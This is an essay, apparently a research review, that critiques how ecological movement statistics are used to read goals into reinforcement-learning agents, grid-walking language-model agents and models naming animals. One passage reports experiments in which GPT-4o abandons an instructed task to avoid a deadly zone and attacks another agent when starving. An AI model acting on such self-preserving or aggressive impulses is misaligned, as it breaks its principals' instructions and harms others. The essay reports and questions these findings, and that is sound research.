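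The agents' adjustment to distance rules out some simple strategies, such as leaving after a fixed number of steps or at a fixed shade of colour, but it doesn't show how they decided when to leave. In one agent that Wispinski and colleagues examined, activity in part of the network rose during each visit, and rose faster before early departures. Recordings from monkeys' brains show the same pattern. When patches were farther apart, activity had to rise further before departure in both the agent and the monkeys, but it rose more slowly only in the monkeys, so similar leaving times can come from different mechanisms.

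*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of agent in a similar task. DreamerV2 learns a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and trains on sequences of events that the model generates. PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns directly from trial and error. The patches were 3, 5, 7 or 9 cells apart. According to the theorem, the best time to stay in a patch is about 24 steps at the shortest distance and 40 at the longest.

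The DreamerV2 agent stayed in each patch for close to the predicted time and took direct routes between patches. The PPO agent stayed far too long, and longest when the patches were closest together, which is when it should have left soonest. It also wandered between patches, especially over longer distances. An observer would probably have called the DreamerV2 agent goal-directed and the PPO agent aimless based on these paths, but both had trained on the same reward, and the paths mainly showed how well each had learned the task.

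Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to anticipate, rather than reward maximization alone, drives efficient leaving. Wispinski and colleagues' results count against this, since their agents had no world model and still came close to the optimum once the researchers allowed for discounting. Those agents trained for 120 million steps, whereas Fonseca and colleagues trained PPO for 1.5 million and did not tune their algorithms or correct the prediction for discounting. PPO's long stays may therefore have more to do with its training than with its lack of a world model.

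### ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained their foraging agents in ForageWorld, a simulated world where an agent can see only a small part of the arena at a time. The agent starts each episode at the centre of a new arena. Food comes from cows, which wander away from fixed spawning points and become scarce where the agent eats them. Predators chase the agent when they see it. The reward depends only on whether the agent keeps its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum, so the agent gets no direct reward for exploring or returning to a place.

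The main agents used PPO with a recurrent network of 512 units. They also trained on a second task, predicting their own position relative to the starting point. The researchers froze the trained agents before testing them in new arenas.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues classified movement by applying the package bayesmove to turning angles and step sizes over a moving window of seven moves. They found short-range, mid-range and long-range movement states. The short-range state tended to occur near food and while eating, and the mid-range state often coincided with predators. The agent's food level, nearby cows, predators and uncertainty about its own position all helped predict switches between states.

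An observer who saw only the path would probably have labelled the short-range state as area-restricted search. The rest of the log suggests that much of this state was eating and that some of the mid-range movement was escape. The movement statistics divided the path into meaningful parts, but the researchers needed the other variables to interpret those parts. Vision also affected the paths. Agents that could see only ahead often searched more densely and locally, although their reward was the same.

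Early in training, the agents stayed near the starting point for long periods, a strategy the researchers call "fishing". After about 20,000 rounds of training, they abruptly began to travel farther. A search detector could misclassify the early waiting as intensive search. Sleep could cause the same error later, because trained agents slept about 26% of the time and could not move while asleep.

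Trained agents also sometimes returned to their starting point. A test that treats that point as the candidate goal might show attraction to it, although being there earns no reward in itself. The researchers suggest that the agents may have gone back to reorient themselves.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues then modelled which food patches the agents chose to revisit, using 7,978 observations from five agents. They treated each choice as made 50 moves before the agent ate in a patch. Agents showed the clearest preferences for patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows. They also tended to avoid patches where they had met more predators, while nearby water made no difference.

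The researchers interpret these preferences as choices guided by memory, but a wanderer without memory might also show some of them. The model did not include the distance to each patch, and a recently visited patch is probably close. The analysis also counted a choice only when the agent ate, and a wanderer would be more likely to eat where there were many cows. The effects were also small. The reported log-likelihood implies that the model gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

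Simulated random walkers in the same arenas would show how strong these preferences can be without memory, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not compare the agents' paths or patch choices with any random-walk null model. In an April 2026 article about the work, they write that the agents foraged "not just by walking in random patterns". That is probably true, since the agents took direct routes to patches outside their view, but the patch-choice model does not establish it.

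An experiment with memoryless agents gives better evidence. Without a recurrent network, agents often became trapped in local loops and survived for much less time, so the main agents needed memory to range widely. A search detector could easily misclassify these loops as area-restricted search, because both involve repeated winding movement in a small area.

The researchers looked for memory and planning inside the network by trying to predict the agent's past and future positions from its current internal state. They fitted a linear model to the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the rest. The model predicted positions up to 50 to 100 moves into the past and future better than a baseline that used the agents' average displacement.

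The predictions of future positions are weaker evidence of planning than they may seem, because persistence alone makes a walker partly predictable. A correlated random walk whose turning angles have an average cosine of 0.9 advances an average of 9 cells in the direction of its current heading before that heading loses its influence. A decoder could exploit this by reading only the agent's current position and heading. Testing the same kind of decoder on simulated correlated random walks would show how much of its success requires a plan.

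When the researchers removed the position-prediction task from training, the decoder did no better than chance, but the agents' movement patterns barely changed. These agents performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones. They may have stored their position in a form that a linear decoder could not read, or found their way by other means. Agents can therefore move in similar ways even when a linear decoder can read position from one network and not from another. The 2026 article acknowledges that it is very difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent moving toward food is planning its route, deciding from moment to moment using memory, or following a simple heuristic.

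## Movement statistics applied to language-model agents on grids

A language-model agent often writes down its reasoning before each move, but its trajectory on a grid looks like a reinforcement learner's. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) drew the same inference directly from such trajectories that ecologists draw from animal tracks. They tested agents running on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, in a simulated 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move one cell and 1 to stay put. It gained 50 units by stepping onto a food cell, which used up the food, and died if it ran out of energy.

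When an agent foraged alone, it made long movements more often than a random walk did, and the pattern was similar across models. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the agents explored in a goal-directed way and compare the behaviour to area-restricted search.

### Moving farther than a random walk

Masumori and Ikegami do not describe their baseline random walk. On a grid, a walker that picks one of four directions at random for each move typically ends about 4.5 cells from its start after 20 moves, compared with about 8.5 for one that repeats its last direction 70% of the time. If the baseline had no such persistence, the comparison can't distinguish exploration from a tendency to keep going straight.

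Language models may also favour certain directions. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026), nine models steered a simulated robot and tended to choose "up" and "right". An agent with that habit drifts toward one corner, so it too would end up farther from its starting point than a random walk.

The agents could also see food up to two cells away in each direction, according to the paper's methods, though an example prompt lists food three cells away. The prompt gives each visible food item's exact position relative to the agent, and the example has ten. An agent that always walks to the nearest item doesn't need memory or exploration. It would probably still travel farther than a random walker, because it has already eaten the food behind it. Such an agent is pursuing something, but it is only walking toward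 food it can already see.

The comparison with area-restricted search has even less support. Masumori and Ikegami did not measure turning or speed after the agents ate, and unusually long movements are, if anything, evidence against area-restricted search. Their logs should be enough to run the test that Ross and Winterhalder used on blowgun hunters, because each meal appears as a 50-unit jump in an agent's energy. It would also help to compare the agents with two simulated baselines, a random walk with the agents' own turning angles and a forager that walks to the nearest visible food.

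### A power law for staying put

Masumori and Ikegami also measured how long GPT-4o-mini agents stayed still and how long they kept moving in runs where the agents could reproduce. They report that the lengths of stays followed a power law with an exponent of 4.03, and the lengths of movement bouts followed an exponential distribution. They infer that decisions about staying involve complex considerations, while movement follows simpler rules.

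An exponent of 4.03 lies outside the Lévy range. It also describes waiting times rather than step lengths, and the deer data that researchers once took for a Lévy pattern were likewise feeding times. If the fit starts at one time step, it implies that about 93% of stays last a single step and only about one in 3,000 lasts ten or more. Long stays, which would best distinguish a power law from other distributions, are therefore very rare.

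The paper reports no alternative fits for either distribution. It gives a value of 4.02 for the exponential without explaining what the number means. If it is a rate per time step, fewer than 2% of movement bouts would have lasted longer than one step. If it is an average, bouts would have lasted about four steps on average. Bhandari and colleagues were more careful with their evolved foragers, fitting both a Lévy walk and a model of intermittent search to the same paths and calculating a score to show which fit better.

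Even a well-supported power law would not show that an agent was weighing complex considerations. In another of Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, an agent with 343 units of energy and ten food items in view stayed where it was. Its notes from the three previous steps repeated nearly the same sentences about "environmental assessment". The agent reads these notes before each decision, so every stay may make the next one more likely. If the chance of staying grows with repetition, long stays become more common than under an exponential distribution, even if the agent is only copying its earlier notes.

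### Agents told where to go

Another experiment by Masumori and Ikegami is more informative because the agents had a stated destination. They told each agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, GPT-4o complied in every trial. When the route crossed a poison zone, described in the prompt as deadly, it complied in only a third of trials and made an average of 11 moves near the zone in directions other than north. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied in every trial under both conditions.

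A test for attraction to the treasure would have given a much weaker result for GPT-4o in the second condition, although its instruction was the same. The researchers changed only the danger, so they could show that it altered the path, which is much better evidence than the distances the agents travelled. But this doesn't establish a survival instinct, because the prompt told the agents what would kill them. Framing also mattered in a separate experiment with two starving agents, where GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt added that it was a player in a simulation game. Each condition seems to have had only six trials, since every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth.

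Arghal and colleagues also started from a known goal. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square by the shortest route on fully visible grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on grids without obstacles to 66.6% on the most maze-like ones.

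The perfect score on open grids is good evidence that the goal square guided the moves. An agent that only favoured "up" and "right" would make wrong moves whenever the goal lay in another direction. *Where to Search* (Song, 2025) reports similar behaviour when several models chose steps toward a target on an empty 5-by-5 grid. In the case Song illustrates, every move that a model chose in a majority of its answers reduced the distance to the target. The models still preferred some of these equally good moves to others, so a directional habit can persist when more than one move leads toward the goal.

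Arghal and colleagues checked for such habits by reflecting, rotating and transposing 300 grids, and by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected success or accuracy. They conclude that the agent responded to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

This test could miss a directional habit if the original grids already place goals in every direction. Suppose a model moves correctly 90% of the time when the goal is to the right and 70% when it is to the left. Reflection would raise its score by 20 points on half of the grids and lower it by 20 on the other half. The test measures whether scores consistently rise or fall, so it would not detect the habit. The researchers could detect it by comparing the absolute size of each change with the variation between repeated runs on the same grid.

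The model's attraction to the useless key is harder to measure. Three-quarters of its non-optimal moves led toward the key, but only about 3% of all moves were non-optimal. A random wrong move would often lead toward the key too, so that share needs to be compared with the share expected by chance. In another set of grids with two equally short routes, the model took the route with a useless key in 67.3% of runs, but the paper does not report how often it took the same route when the key was absent.

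Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler possible explanation is that the model was over-applying its prompt, which described keys and doors at length and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. Removing those lines from the prompt would help separate the two explanations.

### Reading the agent's map

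A wrong move can be sensible if the agent has a wrong picture of the grid. Arghal and colleagues reconstructed GPT-OSS-20B's picture using probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes predicted whether each cell contained a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. The resulting maps were correct for roughly 70% of cells. They usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions but showed walls poorly.

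On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. This share was 88.4% on grids with few obstacles and 37.4% on the most maze-like ones. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from the agent's inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

That inference is plausible, but it also needs a baseline. On an open map, two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal, so even an unrelated map would make many wrong moves look right. Repeating the calculation with maps decoded from other grids would show how many. The reverse calculation is less favourable to the decoded maps, because between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the map, depending on grid size, were right on the real grid. If the maps captured what the agent believed, its moves should fit the maps better than the real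 grid, but they fitted the maps slightly worse (82.5% against about 87%).

Arghal and colleagues attribute this to using only the probe's single best guess, which discards the network's uncertainty about where things are. When they accepted several likely positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But accepting more positions also creates more ways for a move to count as right.

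A second kind of probe was used to read the agent's plan from the model's internal activity. The best version predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activity after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 42% from activity before reasoning. From the earlier activity, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is too low because the agent often keeps going in the same direction.

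A network may also hold information that it does not use. To test whether the model used the information, the researchers ran it on pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied internal activity from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, while copying all layers always did. They copied only three layers individually, so the information that controls the move may be spread across the network or concentrated in another layer. Copying all layers is close to showing the model the other grid, so that result is weaker evidence than it may seem.

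### When weak ability looks like aimlessness

Arghal and colleagues used fully visible grids because their models did badly when they could see only nearby cells. GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Its written reasoning focused on the next step and did not take into account where it had been.

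Every agent had instructions to reach a goal square, but an observer with only these paths would find low straightness and long residence times, and might conclude that the agent was wandering or searching a small area. Arghal and colleagues give no error rates for these trials, so the trials illustrate the problem but don't show how common it was.

Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separate poor exploration from poor use of discoveries when agents search for hidden rewards. They calculate the most reward an agent could have collected using only what it had discovered. If the best possible total is 12, the discoveries would allow 9 and the agent collected 3, then it lost 3 by exploring poorly and 6 by failing to use what it discovered. Most of the models they tested explored poorly. Low reward alone would not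 have shown this, since a good explorer may pass up rewards to look elsewhere.

In Sandfuchs and colleagues' experiments, reported by early 2026, models were given the goal's location but saw the rest of a 19-by-21 map only as they moved. Models trained to reason, such as GPT-5, reliably reached the goal but took more moves than the shortest route, which required 24 to 26. The preference for moving "up" and "right" sometimes trapped models in loops.

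Models have since improved so much that these results are a poor guide to present ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle worlds in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives 30.2% as the highest score in July 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra later reached 99.9%, and that in one configuration it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and both Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 above 97%.

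The same GPT-6 Astra solved only 11 of 50 mazes in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7. The mazes were on grids of 8 by 8 to 14 by 14 cells and contained keys, doors, switches and gates. The models saw the mazes only as images and had to work out what each object did. Neither model solved any of the 35 mazes with a switch.

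In its failed runs, GPT-6 Astra reached a median of 16 cells, but its last 30 steps covered a median of only 7, all of which it had visited before. A search detector could easily label these last steps area-restricted search. In a position log, Claude Opus 5.5 would often seem to be resting, because 59% of its last 30 actions before it got stuck changed nothing.

The attempted actions, however, suggest that both models were trying to make progress but misunderstood how the objects worked. Across all its runs, Claude Opus 5.5 tried 570 times to pick up a key from the neighbouring cell, although this works only from the key's own cell. GPT-6 Astra repeatedly tried to open gates as if they were doors, instead of using the switch.

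Memory may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra. It scored 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, but at best 62.7% with only the notes it chose to keep. In the mazes, it received a summary of earlier events involving keys, doors and switches, but images of only the three previous steps. The maze experiments did not test a longer history. An observer who finds a loop should therefore check what the agent could remember before concluding that it had no goal.

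### Exploring without a task

When an agent has no assigned task, an observer can't test its path against a given goal but can measure how much of an unfamiliar world it discovers. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) told language models to explore three text-based worlds freely for up to 100 steps, and counted how many important places, objects and possible actions each model found. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% on average, GPT-4.1 49.3%, and three small open models between 22% and 31%.

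Some agents had low coverage despite long runs, while others stopped early. In a simulated science laboratory, Qwen3-4B used 88 steps on average but found only 29% of what there was to find. In a simulated household, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after about 12 steps and found 11%, after reinforcement learning on tasks. Task training reduced coverage in all six comparisons between a model and its trained version. Ye and colleagues see this as evidence that task training encourages narrow behaviour. But the trained agents also stopped sooner in five of the six comparisons, so shorter runs may explain part of the loss.

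To test whether the exploration was useful, the researchers gave each explorer's summary to the same small model and had it attempt tasks. Summaries from Claude Opus 4.5 raised that model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while summaries from small models slightly lowered it. This test shows whether an agent learned something from its exploration, which an observer can't tell from how widely it moved.

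In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 alone for much longer, giving each 30 hours on its own copy of a simulated island. The world and the agents' immediate context reset every hour, but their written notes remained. The agents had no assigned task, though a file described them as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring.

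The agents set goals for themselves. One tried to hop around a ring of eight blocks without touching the ground, and another laid out a new figure in each of 25 consecutive hours. Both activities involve winding movement in a small area, so a search detector could flag them as searching even though the agents weren't looking for anything. The agents announced many such goals in writing, and ecologists never have that kind of evidence about animals.

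*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current language-model agents explore randomly rather than curiously. It defines a curious agent as one that predicts how its surroundings will respond, learns from the result in a way that outlasts its immediate context, and chooses actions that it expects to improve its predictions. The island agents met some of these conditions. One noticed that a block thrown during a jump went unusually high, predicted that throwing while falling would have the opposite effect, confirmed this and recorded it for later sessions. It is less clear whether the agents generally chose actions because they expected them to improve their predictions.

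An observer can also misread a path by mistaking a missing skill for a preference. Maps of the agents' positions show that agent 9 spent time on high platforms, while agent 12 never did. Agent 12 was also the only agent whose notes did not include the technique for jumping onto platforms, so its path may not reflect a preference for low ground. It stayed on the ground even in later tests, including one that asked it to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point.

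Cloos and colleagues showed that an agent's abilities can depend on such notes. When they erased one technique from agent 2's notes, the average number of towers it built in an hour fell from six to two. Adding the jumping technique to agent 12's notes would show whether it had stayed on the ground only because it didn't know the technique.

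## Search through words and ideas by language models

Most language-model agents write lists, read documents and choose among options rather than move through a physical space or across a grid. An observer can still treat each choice as a position and the sequence of choices as a trajectory, given a way to measure the distance between two choices. Researchers have tried this mostly with lists of animals, because psychologists had already compared how people produce such lists to foraging.

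### Distance between words

An embedding represents a word or longer text as a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. An early model called BEAGLE starts by giving every word a vector of 1,000 random numbers. It then processes a large body of text and, for each word, adds up the random vectors of nearby words. "Bee" and "honey" get similar vectors because they often occur together, as do "bee" and "wasp" because they occur near the same words.

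The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine. The vectors (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) each have length 3, so their cosine is 8/9 and their cosine distance is 0.11. With this measure, an observer can calculate step lengths and turning angles for a list of words, but several assumptions behind the ecological tests no longer hold.

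The distance between two words depends on the embedding, whereas a map has one natural measure of distance. Under cosine distance, a detour can also be shorter than the direct route. If three vectors point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, neighbours are 0.29 apart and the outer two are 1 apart. The path through the middle vector has a length of 0.59. Dividing the direct distance by this length gives a straightness of 1.7, although no path on land can exceed 1.

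Turning angles also depend on the number of dimensions. An aimless walker in two dimensions turns by every angle equally often, but in 1,000 dimensions it turns by about 90 degrees at nearly every step, because two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. For a list of words picked at random, the typical turn is about 120 degrees, which an observer who expected uniform turning angles would mistake for a strong tendency to double back.

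The steps are not independent either, because a list of animals should not contain repeats and a language model chooses each word based on everything it has already written. An observer can account for some of this by shuffling the list many times and comparing the real order with the shuffled ones.

Finally, first-passage time and residence time both depend on how long an animal stays somewhere, and a person's pauses between words carry similar information. But a language model spends roughly the same time on each token, so the observer needs a substitute for time, such as the probability that the model gave to the token it produced.

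### People naming animals

In *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, Hills, Jones and Todd (2012) asked 141 students to type as many animals as they could in three minutes. The students named 36.8 on average. Psychologists had long known that people name animals in clusters, such as several pets and then several African animals. Hills and colleagues wanted to know whether people leave a cluster for the same reason that an animal leaves a patch of food.

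They sorted the animals into 22 overlapping categories and counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it. In "dog, cat, giraffe", the switch comes at "giraffe". They used the pauses between words as a measure of the rate of finding food. The marginal value theorem predicts that people will leave a cluster when the next word in it takes as long to find as the average word in the whole task.

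The pauses fitted this prediction. The second word in a cluster came faster than the student's average, and later words came more slowly. The last pause before a switch was near the average, and the first word of the new cluster took longer. The cluster also seemed to be running out before a switch, because the last animal named was less similar to the remaining animals than the first one named after the switch.

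The evidence that students left clusters at the best moment is weaker. For 132 of the 141 students, the last pause in a cluster did not differ significantly from their average, but each student made a limited number of switches, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Students whose last pause was further from their average, in seconds, also named fewer animals. This may partly reflect overall speed, because a student who did everything at half speed would name half as many animals and have twice the difference in seconds while following the same rule.

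Hills and colleagues also compared two models of how the students searched their memories. One always chose the next animal by combining its frequency in text with its similarity to the last animal. The other did the same except at switches, where it used only frequency. The switching model fitted better for 85 students when the categories defined the switches, and for 131 when they placed a switch wherever the similarity between successive words dipped. The larger number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second definition lets the model ignore similarity exactly where similarity was low.

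### Random walks that look like foraging

Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015), in *Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging*, reproduced the main results with a walker that makes no decisions about when to leave. Their network came from an experiment in which people saw a word and gave the first words it brought to mind. It linked 5,018 words, including 165 animals used in the analysis. The walker started at "animal" and followed links at random, and the program recorded each animal the first time the walker reached it.

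Abbott and colleagues measured the pause before each new animal as the number of moves since the previous new one. If the walker visits "dog", "cat", "dog" and "mouse", then "mouse" has a pause of 2, because the walker first returned to "dog". They ran 141 walks for each of four versions of the walker. In all four, the first animal in a cluster took longer than average and the second took less time than average. The pause before a switch did not differ significantly from the average in at least 138 of each version's 141 walks. Walkers whose last pause was further from their average also found fewer animals, as in the human data.

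A random walk based on BEAGLE's similarities did not produce the same pauses. Abbott and colleagues traced the difference to clustering, which was clear in the association network and faint in BEAGLE. To check this, they built a minimal walker that knows only which animals share a cluster. From animal $j$, it moves to animal $i$ with probability

$$P(j \to i) = \begin{cases} (1-p)/C_j & \text{if they share a cluster} \\ p/(n - C_j - 1) & \text{if they do not} \end{cases}$$

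where $C_j$ is the number of other animals that share a cluster with $j$, $n$ is the total number of animals and $p$ is a fixed chance of leaving. This walker also paused like a forager.

It does so because a cluster runs out of new names even if nobody keeps track of which have been used. Suppose a cluster contains 10 animals and the walker has named 2 of them. Of the 9 moves it can make within the cluster, 8 lead to a new name. Once it has named 9, only 1 in 9 does. The pauses therefore grow longer, and the pause before the first name in the next cluster includes every move made in the old cluster after its last new name.

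*Hidden Processes in Structural Representations* (Jones, Hills and Todd, 2015) objects in reply that the association network already contains the process it is supposed to explain. People who say "cat" in response to "dog" are retrieving words from memory, and naming animals is almost the same task. One could likewise build a network from the lists of animals themselves and "predict" those lists perfectly without explaining anything. Jones and colleagues call this a Turk problem, after the eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. They compare it to the dispute over Lévy walks in ecology, where researchers had inferred how animals search without looking closely enough at where the food was.

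The reply is a strong objection to the random walk as a theory of human memory, but a weaker defense of inferring strategy from pauses. The minimal walker took only its value of $p$ from the association data, and the rest came from the same categories that Hills and colleagues had used. *Simple Search Algorithms on Semantic Networks Learned from Language Use* (2016) also reports that random walks can reproduce the human pattern on networks that do not come from association data. Abbott and colleagues suggest an experiment that could separate the two accounts by offering people hints and testing whether they ask for one at the moments the marginal value theorem predicts.

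*Optimal Foraging in Memory Retrieval* (Moore, 2025) repeated the comparison with a modern OpenAI embedding model and 550 animals. The walker chose its next animal with probability proportional to $e^{s/T}$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity to the current animal and $T$ is 0.027. With $T$ this low, an animal whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's is about 40 times as likely to come next.

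When Moore embedded only the animals' names, the walk did not resemble foraging, and walkers whose last pause was further from their average found more animals instead of fewer. Moore then embedded a sentence that GPT-4o had written to describe each animal. This sharpened the clusters, and the same random walk showed both human patterns. A more elaborate walker, which could reject moves and was designed to leave a cluster as its value fell, never reproduced the pauses.

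Moore concludes that this supports Hills and colleagues against Abbott and colleagues. The opposite conclusion seems more natural, because a plain random walk passed the test for strategic foraging and the walker designed to be strategic failed it. The embeddings do avoid the most direct form of the Turk problem, since they don't come from people's word associations. But Moore chose the value of $T$ that gave the best results and added the descriptions after the bare names had clustered poorly, so the experiment shows that a random walk can produce the pattern, but not that it usually will.

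### Language models naming animals

Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026), in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared lists from 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The people had three minutes, while the models had no time limit and were instead given list lengths drawn from the human lists. To make the models' lists more varied, the researchers told the models to play people in 30 occupations. They also ran the models at eight temperatures from 0 to 1, where temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word.

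The researchers calculated three measures. The average distance between successive positions shows how far the list moves at each step. Entropy is meant to show how unpredictable the step sizes are. Distance to the centroid, the average of all the animals' vectors, shows how widely the list spreads. People scored higher than every model on all three, although the researchers had expected the models to take larger and less predictable steps.

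Raising the temperature did not make the models consistently more like people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to people in step size and entropy at temperatures of 0.75 and 0.90, but its spread matched theirs only at 0.60. Paris-Colombo and colleagues conclude that no setting reproduced the whole human profile. A "match" here means that a test found no significant difference, which is more likely with few lists.

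None of the three measures is quite a measure of movement. Shuffling a list would not change the distance to the centroid. To calculate entropy, the researchers labelled each step as above or below the list's own median. This puts about half the steps of any list in each group, so the ordinary entropy of the labels would always be near its maximum. It is therefore unclear what the reported differences reflect.

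The step sizes also depend on the list's length, because each position is the embedding of the whole list so far. The third position might be "cat dog shark", and one more word changes a long list less than a short one. If the embedding were the average of the words' vectors, the cosine distance between successive positions would shrink roughly as the inverse square of the list's length, so a step at the fiftieth word would be about 100 times shorter than one at the fifth. Steps that shrink at this rate follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, whatever the words are. Fitting a Lévy walk to them could therefore give an exponent in the Lévy range that came entirely from embedding the whole list at each step.

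Because the lists were matched in length, this affects people and models about equally, so the comparison between them can still be sound. But Paris-Colombo and colleagues also say that the larger human steps are consistent with Lévy-walk accounts of memory search. A larger average step is not evidence of a Lévy walk, and the researchers did not fit any distribution to the step lengths.

### Signals inside the model

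With open models, researchers can also examine what happens inside the network before a switch. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) had five small models name animals 100 times each and grouped the animals using the same kind of categories as the human studies. Clusters averaged 2.2 to 3.2 animals. Every model gave lower probabilities to animals that began a new cluster than to animals that continued one, a rough counterpart to the longer pause people make before switching clusters.

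For four of the models, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, which converts activity in an intermediate layer of the network into a score for each word the model might say. They counted how many of the 25 highest-scoring words were animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. The lower this count, the more likely the model was to switch categories. Scores for words describing a category, such as "water", also rose before the model moved into that category.

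The count might fall simply because the category has fewer animals left to name. Leckie and colleagues therefore tested whether it predicted switches better than the number of unnamed animals in the whole category. It did in three of the four models, but in two of those three only in the last fifth of the layers. Activity there is close to the model's final choice of word, so those two results may reflect little more than the model being about to name something else.

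They then looked for a general signal of switching by training a classifier on the network's activity and testing it on categories it had not seen. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, activity just before the next animal gave an AUC of 0.72, meaning that, given one position before a switch and one before an ordinary animal, the classifier scored the first higher 72% of the time. The AUC rose to 0.87 once the model was producing the animal, but by then the classifier was recognising a switch rather than predicting it. The signal also grew stronger as each cluster went on, as activity does in two regions of the human brain during the same task. Wispinski and colleagues found a similar build-up in their patch-foraging agents.

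Leckie and colleagues tested whether the signal affects switching by adding it to the network's activity, or subtracting it, while the model was writing, a technique called steering. Gemma-2-9B normally switched at 29% of its animals. Adding the signal at one layer raised the rate to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 7%. At the most effective layers of every model, steering had significantly larger effects than a control that added a random signal of the same size. Subtracting the signal worked less well in Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers could not explain why.

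The reduced switching does not look much like better use of a patch, because a forager that stayed longer in a patch would keep finding new food there. In the example that Leckie and colleagues print, the steered model names horse, dog, cat, cow, pig, goat and chicken, then keeps returning to cow, pig and goat. Counting only new animals would show how much of the reduction comes from repetition.

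Even so, the internal evidence shows, as the lists cannot, that a walk with a fixed chance of leaving a cluster describes these language models poorly. Abbott and colleagues' minimal walker is such a walk, and any apparent response to a shrinking supply comes from wasted moves. In the language models, the chance of switching rises as candidates in the current category run out, and the researchers can change it directly.

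This evidence does not establish that the models follow the marginal value theorem, which requires comparing the current patch with what is available elsewhere. A network could become more likely to switch as the remaining animals in a category become less probable, without making this comparison. One test would be to use the prompt to forbid some of the other categories, which should lead a model that makes the comparison to stay longer in the current one. Leckie and colleagues also point out that their models are small compared with the leading ones, and that the same signals may not appear in other kinds of search.

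### Searching for a material

A path can look aimless even when the search is going well. In *Training-Free Active Learning Framework in Materials Science with Large Language Models*, Wang, Espinosa Castañeda and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose which experiment to try next. One of their four data sets described 73 polymer membranes made under different conditions, and the aim was to find the stiffest. The model read the results so far and proposed a new experiment in words. A second program then found the membrane in the data set that best matched the proposal and returned its measured stiffness.

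The researchers treated each membrane as a point whose coordinates were its features, rescaled to be comparable, and added up the straight-line distances between successive choices. On the membrane data, the language model moved about as far as a random walk through the same points, and its path showed little sign of settling down. Yet it found the best membrane far sooner than the random walk did, needing on average fewer than 22 membranes, or less than 30% of the data. Picking membranes in random order would take about 37.

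An observer who had only the distances would have wrongly concluded that the model was choosing at random, by applying an assumption about animals. Travel takes an animal time and energy, so one that knows where it is going has a reason to take short, direct routes. Here a very different experiment takes no more time or energy than a similar one, so a well-informed searcher has no reason to stay nearby. Gaussian process regression, a conventional statistical method, travelled the shortest distances on all four data sets but took longer to find the best membrane.

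It is less clear how the model chose so well. The membrane data were unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that it drew on general knowledge of materials, but they do not rule out chance. The matching program may also have lengthened the path, because even when the model proposed a small change, the closest available membrane could be quite different from the previous one.

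A better test would compare each option the language model chooses with those it passed over, as step-selection analysis does, but score the options by their results instead of their distance. If the model keeps choosing membranes from the stiffest fifth of those remaining, it is not choosing at random, however far apart the chosen membranes are.

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, analysed choices in a similar way in the game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them to discover up to 720 elements. The researchers tested whether two properties of an element predicted that a player would use it. One was uncertainty,

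$$U = \sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{t + 1}}$$

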